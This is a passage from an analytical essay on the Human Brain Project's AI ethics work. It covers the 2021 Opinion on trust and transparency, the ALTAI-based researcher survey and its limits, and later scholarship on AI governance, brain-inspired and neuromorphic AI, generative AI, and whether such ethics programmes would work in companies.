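The team's third Opinion began with a wider discussion of AI in society. In March 2019 experts in law, ethics, politics, culture, economics and social science met in Copenhagen for a workshop. The Danish Board of Technology's *AI 360* lists their recommendations, mostly addressed to governments. They wanted officials to approve algorithms case by case, much as regulators do with chemicals, and companies to test regularly for bias and publish the results in their annual reports. Other ideas included an AI ombudsperson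 and a tax on companies' turnover in the EU.

The experts also named problems that their recommendations would not solve. They saw no good way to prevent an unequal distribution of AI's benefits and risks in the short or long term, and no adequate way to protect social cohesion by 2025. The workshop report went to the Commission and the HBP, and became the basis for a Europe-wide consultation of citizens that autumn.

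The Human Brain Project's *Opinion on Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* followed two years later, on 8 March 2021 according to a project list of publications. Researchers from four institutions wrote it to work out what the project could learn from the public debate about AI and what it could add. According to SHERPA's *Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, they drew on consultations, webinars and workshops with citizens, scientists and policymakers. They found obstacles to trustworthy AI in commercialisation, technology transfer between countries, dual use, and the field's treatment of gender and diversity.

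The Opinion's six recommendations, unlike the Copenhagen proposals, are addressed to the HBP itself and concern how it should handle the ethics of AI in its final phase and in the move to EBRAINS. Bernd Stahl and the philosopher Arleen Salles were due to present them at a public webinar on 30 March 2021, with discussants from SHERPA and SIENNA, two EU projects on the ethics of new technology. The HBP's response to the recommendations is much less well documented than its follow-up on dual use. The timing was unhelpful, because the team published the Opinion with about two and a half years of the project left, and the Foresight Lab, some of whose members had helped to write it, had already closed.

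While writing the Opinion, the team found that HBP scientists disagreed about which parts of their work counted as AI and where in the project that work took place, which soon became a practical problem.

### The survey of 2021

In January 2021 an EU ethics review required the HBP to explain how any AI it significantly used or developed met the criteria for trustworthiness. The HBP had to report on bias, safety, human rights and fairness, and describe how people would keep "meaningful control" over important decisions. Its funding rules had not previously covered AI, so this was a new duty in the project's eighth year.

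The reviewers pointed to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire that an EU expert group had published in 2020. The group had earlier set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as human oversight, technical safety and accountability. ALTAI breaks each requirement into questions that developers answer about their own systems. Stahl and Leach describe how they adapted it for the HBP in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (2022). To their knowledge, nobody had studied the use of an AI impact assessment outside the setting where it was developed.

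The organisers consulted researchers before drafting the survey, tested it on AI experts and the Ethics Advisory Board, and added a question about subliminal manipulation, which the draft EU AI Act had made prominent. The project's directors endorsed the survey. Work package managers sent it out on 15 October 2021, and it closed four weeks later, after the organisers had followed up with tasks that had not responded. They received 129 responses, covering 97 of the project's 114 tasks. The report went to the Commission on 31 December.

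Stahl and Leach decided afterwards to publish the data as research and asked the respondents for consent. This left 115 responses for the article. Two screening questions then removed most of them:

1. Do you develop or use AI in the HBP? Seventy-five people said no and left the survey, and 40 said yes.
2. Is the system designed to interact with, guide or take decisions for people in ways that affect them or society? This was the test of whether a system was "significant". Twenty-six of the 40 said no and left, and 14 said yes.

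So the questions about harm went to 14 people, or 12 percent of those in the analysis. Two described their system as self-learning or autonomous, and the other 12 reported some form of human oversight. Their answers to the main questions about risk were:

| Could the system… | Yes, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| affect human agency or autonomy? | 4 |
| have damaging effects if it failed or someone attacked or misused it? | 8 |
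| do harm if its accuracy were low? | 8 |
| do harm if it were unreliable or its results hard to reproduce? | 7 |
| lend itself to malicious or inappropriate use? | 6 |
| affect privacy, personal integrity or data protection? | 2 |
| produce biased or discriminatory outcomes? | 3 |
| use subliminal techniques? | 2 |
| harm the environment? | 3 |
| affect human work? | 6 |
| harm society or democracy? | 3 |

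Limiting the survey to "significant" systems was meant to shorten it for people whose work raised no obvious concern, and the screening did so. But the second question was about what a system is designed to do, which gave it much the same weakness the ethics team had criticised in the EU's dual-use rules, their reliance on researchers' intentions. Someone who writes general-purpose software for other scientists could truthfully say that it was not designed to guide or decide for anyone, and would never reach the question about misuse. This weakness matters for software like the Neurorobotics Platform, whose developers worried about what strangers might do with it.

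Stahl and Leach also asked respondents who had identified a risk what they were doing about it. Some gave concrete answers. One team compared its model's results with known good ones, and another regularly tested every change to its code, though neither said how accurate the system had to be. A third respondent thought a robot arm might move out of bounds and planned a way to shut it down.

Other respondents left the problem to whoever would use the system. A platform provider wrote that the risk to human autonomy depended on the application and that very few users were "in the relevant territory". Another respondent relied on the agreement users sign to get an EBRAINS account. A respondent from a medical project answered that the clinicians would "overview the results and make the final decision". Someone else described an AI diagnosis as "simply another piece of information" that the clinical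 team could consider or ignore.

The medical answers are partly persuasive. A doctor should make the final decision about a patient, and a researcher who builds a model cannot supervise every hospital that uses it. But a doctor needs to know roughly when the model is likely to be wrong in order to catch its mistakes, and the person who built it is usually best able to explain that. Guerrero's 2023 overview includes this condition in its notes on brain models, which say that responsibility passes to the user once a model is in use, but that the user must have clear information about its limits. The survey answers that Stahl and Leach quote do not mention giving doctors that information.

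Some answers were weaker still. Four people said that their training data might be biased or lack diversity. One of them attributed the bias to the regions the data came from, but then denied that this raised any issue of diversity or discrimination. Four people said their system had no ethical mechanism to support accountability. Asked how they had brought ethics into its development, one wrote only "GDPR". Another answered "not at all", because the work consisted of training a neural network and raised "No ethical concerns".

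### What the survey could show

Stahl and Leach concluded that researchers with significant AI systems knew about the main ethical issues but often had trouble connecting them to their own work. Some dismissed concerns because their research was at an early stage. Others recognised a bias but did not consider its possible consequences.

Much of Stahl and Leach's criticism concerns the ALTAI questionnaire. They think it is a mistake to treat AI as an ethical issue in itself, because AI is a family of techniques whose ethical importance depends on how people use them. Since nobody has a satisfactory definition of AI, individual researchers had to decide whether their work needed scrutiny. They also had to judge whether a system was "significant", which Stahl and Leach think nobody can know at the research stage. Faced with that uncertainty, people may worry about every conceivable consequence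 or ignore them all. ALTAI also gives little guidance on how to deal with the problems it helps people find, and projects had nowhere to pool their experience of using it.

Stahl and Leach list several weaknesses of their survey. ALTAI recommends that mixed teams discuss the questions together, but they sent an online form to individuals. They skipped the separate assessment of fundamental rights that should come first, though they thought their long work in the HBP had already covered its subject. They also changed some of the wording, which makes comparison with other projects difficult. Fourteen people in one unusual project cannot represent AI research as a whole. Stahl and Leach nevertheless expected their experience to be typical, because ALTAI is a list of questions and other projects would also be tempted to send it to individuals as a survey. This is plausible, and it makes the problems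 they had in applying ALTAI more informative than the counts of answers they collected.

Even so, they say the survey shows that this kind of assessment "has the potential to help identify and address" ethical and social issues. The evidence is better for "identify" than for "address". The survey did find researchers who had given little thought to bias or misuse, and the ethics team may not have learned of them otherwise. It did not show that any system became safer. Respondents described their own safeguards, some of which did not exist yet, and the article reports no independent check of these descriptions. There was also no earlier or later survey to show whether anything had changed.

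The survey also cannot show how many risks it missed. To find out, someone other than the researchers would have had to examine a sample of systems, including some from the 101 people removed by the screening, and compare the results with the survey answers. A second visit a year later could have shown whether the robot arm had its shutdown mechanism. These checks would have been feasible for a few dozen systems, but they would have cost far more than a 15-minute form, and the Commission had asked only for a report.

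According to Guerrero's overview, the AI report found that some researchers did not know the HBP offered any support with ethical issues, although the ethics programme had been running for eight years by the time of the survey. Stahl and Leach promised to work with the respondents on the gaps they had found, but the 2023 overview still lists the lack of awareness among the project's open issues and mentions no remedy.

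## How the experience was applied to AI governance, 2021–2026

Members of the HBP's ethics team began writing about AI policy in general while the project was still running, with support from HBP grants. In *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, five of them argued that policymakers were treating AI as if nobody had governed a new technology before (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021). They thought AI had enough in common with earlier technologies, such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology, for governments to learn from that experience. All emerging technologies are novel and grow quickly, and people expect them to have large effects but don't know what those effects will be.

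Some policymakers disagreed. Ulnicane and colleagues quote a 2016 study for the European Parliament that rejected the internet and mobile phones as starting points for thinking about AI, because future society would be too different. The shared features are a good reason to study earlier technologies, but too general to show whether a particular remedy will work for AI. That depends on details such as who controls the technology and how soon it reaches the public.

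### Six lessons and their evidence

The article draws six lessons for AI:

- Inclusive governance: governments should make decisions together with companies and civil society, and prevent well-funded business interests from taking over the process.
- Wider roles for the state: besides correcting market failures, it can reduce harm, help the public take part and mediate between opposing interests.
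- Societal aims: policy should direct AI at problems such as climate change and inequality, and not only at economic growth.
- International cooperation: countries should stop treating AI as a race that one of them wins. It is an open question whether joint research needs a single site, like the physics laboratory CERN, or a network.
- Computing ethics: most AI ethics borrows its principles from medicine, where people usually agree that the research is worth doing and the main task is to protect patients. Nobody can assume that a new AI product is worth having, so the older field of computer ethics is a better guide.
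- Responsible innovation: developers should adopt an approach much like the AREA activities that the HBP used.

Ulnicane and colleagues analysed 49 policy documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and other groups in Europe and the United States. The documents show that policymakers were enthusiastic about codes of ethics but cautious about regulation, partly because nobody could define AI. Hardly anyone raised this difficulty when discussing codes of ethics, although it applies to them too.

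The documents cannot show which remedies work, so the article bases all six lessons mainly on academic literature about other technologies. Under responsible innovation, it cites the HBP team's 2020 article on neurorobotics as an example of ethicists working with developers, without describing what happened when they did. It could also have used the HBP to test the lesson on computing ethics, since the project had spent years running medical-style approvals while also considering wider questions about the purpose of research.

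The lessons are also very general. Ulnicane and colleagues explain that concrete recommendations have to suit local conditions, which is fair, but a government could accept all six lessons and still not know whether to require a licence for a powerful model.

### Concentrated power

*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, a companion paper by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues based on the same 49 documents, deals more directly with power. It examines how policymakers used the idea of governance to settle public disputes about AI. The paper treats this idea as a "frame", a story that identifies a problem and prescribes a remedy.

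In this story, the problem is that a few large companies control AI, and the remedy is a more active state and more public involvement. An EU advisory committee wrote in 2017 that the "big five" technology companies controlled the vast majority of AI development. Policymakers wanted the state to promote AI and also guarantee its safety, and they expected public debate to reduce bias and inequality.

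Ulnicane and colleagues thought this remedy attractive but incomplete, because public engagement is expensive, people may not agree, and organised interests can take it over. Their example is the European Commission's expert group on AI. The Commission chose its 52 members through an open process, but industry representatives dominated the group, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called its ethics guidelines "ethics washing", meaning that companies talk about ethics to delay binding rules. The same group wrote ALTAI, the questionnaire the HBP used for its AI survey.

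The evidence here comes from the policy documents and other scholars. It is a pity that none comes from the HBP, which had better material than most projects on this weakness of public consultation. It had consulted thousands of citizens and then found it hard to trace what became of their recommendations.

### AI as a group of ecosystems

Stahl argued in *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future* (2021) that the debate about AI ethics was confused because people meant different things by AI. Some meant machine learning, with problems such as biased data. Others meant the digital systems that run more and more of daily life, and worried about jobs or the power of large companies. A third group meant general AI, which raises questions about machine consciousness and humanity's future. Stahl proposed human flourishing as a common standard for judging all three.

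The book describes AI as a set of interacting ecosystems. Companies, regulators, universities, professional bodies and users all respond to one another, and none of them controls the result. If a company pays to remove a bias from its recruitment software, and employers then switch to a cheaper product with the same bias, applicants are no better off. Someone taking an ecosystem view would therefore look at the employers and the regulator as well as the developer.

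Stahl derived three requirements for any attempt to shape such a system. The system's boundary must be clear, so that people know what they are trying to govern. The people involved need enough knowledge and capacity to act, and they need principles for governing the system as a whole. The recommendations include measuring flourishing, finding out what the public wants, and deciding which body is responsible for regulation and enforcement. Stahl (2022) developed the idea further in *Responsible innovation ecosystems*, using AI ethics as the case.

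The book is "primarily based" on SHERPA, a separate EU project on the ethics of AI and big data with 11 partners in six countries. Stahl lists the HBP as one of several other sources. The HBP seems to have contributed mainly a way of thinking. Its ethics managers had called their job "meta-responsibility", and Stahl later used the same term for AI ecosystems.

The ecosystem view helps explain why isolated fixes fail, but it can make responsibility harder to assign. If a harm results from a whole system, every company in it can blame the others. HBP researchers similarly assumed that ethics was somebody else's job. Stahl's recommendation about enforcement partly addresses this concern, but natural ecosystems have no regulator, so it fits the metaphor badly.

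### What is new about brain-inspired AI

Work on brain-inspired AI has a closer connection to the HBP. *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* (Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024) was written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computing researchers who had worked together in the project. It examines whether this kind of AI raises any ethical issue that other AI does not.

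Their method separates practical questions from fundamental ones. For the practical part, an analyst lists possible benefits and risks at four levels: how the system works, how people use it, how people see it, and how it affects society. Take a system that goes on learning after its release, as brains do:

| Level | Possible benefit | Possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | adapts to new conditions | becomes harder to understand as its parameters change |
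| Instrumental | works in more settings | gives its users less control |
| Relational | seems more reliable | makes people feel less capable than the machine |
| Societal | brings benefits to more areas of life | replaces people in more creative work |

The fundamental part deals with goals and concepts. Farisco and colleagues ask why engineers should copy the brain at all, since it may simply be the only intelligence we know well, and a copy might reproduce its faults. They also ask whether a machine that reproduced the abilities behind human moral judgement would be a moral agent. They call human-level brain-inspired AI far-fetched at present, but think ethicists should prepare for it.

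They conclude that brain-inspired AI raises new fundamental issues and some new practical ones, and makes some old ones worse. One new practical risk is "brain hacking", in which someone uses improved knowledge of the brain to read or influence another person's mental states. A new kind of bias could also arise, for example if designers model a system only on adult brains. People may also trust a machine too much because they have heard that it works like a brain.

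This conclusion is bolder than the one in the HBP team's article on neurorobotics, which had found nothing radically new. The case for novelty is strongest for brain hacking, which depends on knowledge of the brain. It is weaker for misplaced trust, since Farisco and colleagues illustrate this with ChatGPT, which people trusted without any such label. Some of their predictions also allow for opposite outcomes. Brain-inspired chips might spread power by making AI cheaper, or concentrate it because only rich companies can afford to develop them.

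The method is good for listing issues to consider. Farisco and colleagues also hope it will help people set priorities, but they give no procedure for ranking the issues and did not test the method with a team building a system. The article came out of an HBP collaboration, but its argument is based on philosophy and technical literature.

### Do current rules fit neuromorphic machines?

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, took up a narrower question in February 2026. Farisco and colleagues had warned that continual learning makes a system less transparent. Kashif and colleagues asked which legal tools would stop working as a result, and found three:

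- Compute thresholds: the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. Neuromorphic chips compute only when spikes arrive, so a count of operations may say little about what they can do.
- Inspection: auditors expect to examine a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A chip that changes its own weights in use may soon differ from the one the auditor approved.
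- Data rules: developers have to document their training data. A device that learns from its surroundings has no fixed dataset, and people nearby may not know that it is learning from them.

The argument about inspection is persuasive, although it applies to any system that keeps learning, whatever chip it runs on. The argument about thresholds has weaker evidence. Kashif and colleagues cite a test in which IBM's NorthPole chip produced about 73 times as much text per unit of energy as an Nvidia H100. But the test measured how efficiently the chip ran a trained language model, while the EU threshold counts the operations used in training. The test also put the H100 at a disadvantage, because it handled one request at a time while the NorthPole system handled 28. The test therefore does not show that a powerful model could stay below the threshold.

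Their survey of existing law is also partly out of date. It lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among binding laws, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Kashif and colleagues propose two new measurements: the energy a chip uses for each result on a standard test, and the share of its weights that change in a given period. If 2,000 of a chip's million weights change, that share is 0.2 percent. A sudden rise could indicate that someone had tampered with the device, and an operator could then restrict it. The share would be easy to log, but a low figure would not prove that the chip was safe because, as Kashif and colleagues observe, microscopic differences in weights can alter how a whole network behaves.

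They mention the HBP's SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS machines as hardware but do not draw on the project's ethics work. The HBP had controlled use of the machines partly through user agreements and an academic licence. Such agreements work the same way regardless of how a chip computes, but they depend on users complying.

Stahl discussed similar problems in 2026 with Mishka Nemes of the consultancy Trilateral Research, at an event on "neuro AI" for the British technology industry. techUK's *Event round-up* (2026) summarises their views together. It warns that monitoring designed for fixed models may not suit systems that keep adapting, and that companies must decide who is responsible when a system's behaviour changes. It advises buyers to ask suppliers how a system learns and how anyone would know it was behaving as intended, and to set rules for brain data before such products are common.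 This is sensible advice for a company, but it relies on suppliers answering honestly and completely.

### Generative AI

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, after the two articles on AI policy. Ulnicane (2024) returned to the subject in *Governance fix?*, which went online in July 2024 and appeared in a 2025 issue of *Policy and Society*. The article examined early international responses to generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the UK's AI Safety Summit.

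Ulnicane found that governments concentrated on managing the risks of generative AI and paid little attention to what it was for. Millions of people were using it, but a small number of rich countries and technical experts were deciding how to govern it. Ulnicane calls this approach a "governance fix", by analogy with the "technological fix", the hope that engineers can solve a social problem without involving the public. *Governance fix for generative AI?*, a shorter account of the same work, describes generative AI as largely a product that companies pushed onto the market without clear public demand.

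As an alternative, Ulnicane proposes large-scale responsible innovation, with the public helping to decide the technology's direction. Since a few companies hold so much power, governments would have to make this possible. Ulnicane uses the same approach as the HBP's ethics programme but draws evidence from international policy and research on governance.

The criticism of narrow expert control is fair, but wide participation may be too slow for dangers that appear within months of a model's release. Focusing on risk can also be reasonable when a technology is already in use and some of its possible harms are severe. Ulnicane's point would still apply to decisions that allow more time, such as which kinds of AI deserve public money.

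### Would the HBP's approach work in an AI company?

The HBP was publicly funded, most of its research was far from becoming a product, and EU ethics reviewers could require it to explain its work. Leading AI developers are mostly private companies that compete with one another and release products quickly. The HBP took almost a year to answer the reviewers' questions about AI, and a company might release several models in that time.

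Much of the work would still be useful, because someone has to notice a dangerous design choice while it is easy to change, and people outside a company seldom hear about it in time. Small, confidential workshops like the HBP's do not require public funding. Appointing a rapporteur in each team and regularly asking about misuse would cost little, and a company could ask before every release instead of once a year.

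Some parts would even be easier in a company. Unlike most HBP scientists, a company that sells access to a model can see much of what its customers do with it and can close their accounts. It loses most of this control if it lets people download the model. Stahl has also extended the argument to business. His *From Corporate Digital Responsibility to Responsible Digital Ecosystems* treats corporate social responsibility and RRI as two established sets of practices for dealing with concerns about technology.

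The main objection is that an ethics team needs someone outside the company who can force it to act. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, supports this with the history of the Asilomar meeting, which people often cite as proof that scientists can govern themselves. In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to set limits on their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. But when federal guidelines based on the meeting came out in June 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing the same evening.

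The city then set up a review board, which met twice a week that autumn. Scientists from Harvard and MIT had to explain their experiments to non-specialists, under threat of a complete ban. Residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The rules the city passed in February 1977 went beyond the federal ones. The biotechnology industry flourished there afterwards.

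The HBP's record supports this objection. Its ethics team could only advise, and several of the clearest changes, including the data protection officer's post and the AI survey, followed outside pressure. A company's ethics team would have less outside pressure to support it, and would be asking its employer to give up sales.

In *Responsible innovation ecosystem governance*, Smolka and Böschen describe a related weakness of work that brings ethicists and scientists together. It often focuses on single events or settings and neglects the wider system. For example, an ethics team might persuade its own company to delay an AI model, but it could not stop a competitor from releasing one.

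The HBP writers have a partial reply, since they never claimed that ethicists in laboratories were enough. Ulnicane and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such work should be part of wider governance, and Stahl wanted a body responsible for enforcement. The Cambridge case also partly supports them, because the city had the power to ban the research but still needed people who could understand and explain the experiments. A company's ethics team could do this for a regulator, provided the company let it speak freely.

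Outside power can also weaken an ethics programme, as the HBP team found when compliance displaced its other work. A company facing heavy fines might likewise assign its ethicists to paperwork. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring companies to publish their ethics team's objections to a release and explain why they went ahead, although staff might then put less in writing.

Governments are not neutral enforcers either. The companion paper found that policymakers wanted the state to both promote and police AI. Most of the uses that worried the HBP's dual-use team, such as political manipulation, surveillance and weapons, are also ones that governments themselves might pursue. A regulator that answers only to the government would be poorly placed to prevent them, so independent courts and elected local bodies, like the council in Cambridge, would have to do some of the regulating.
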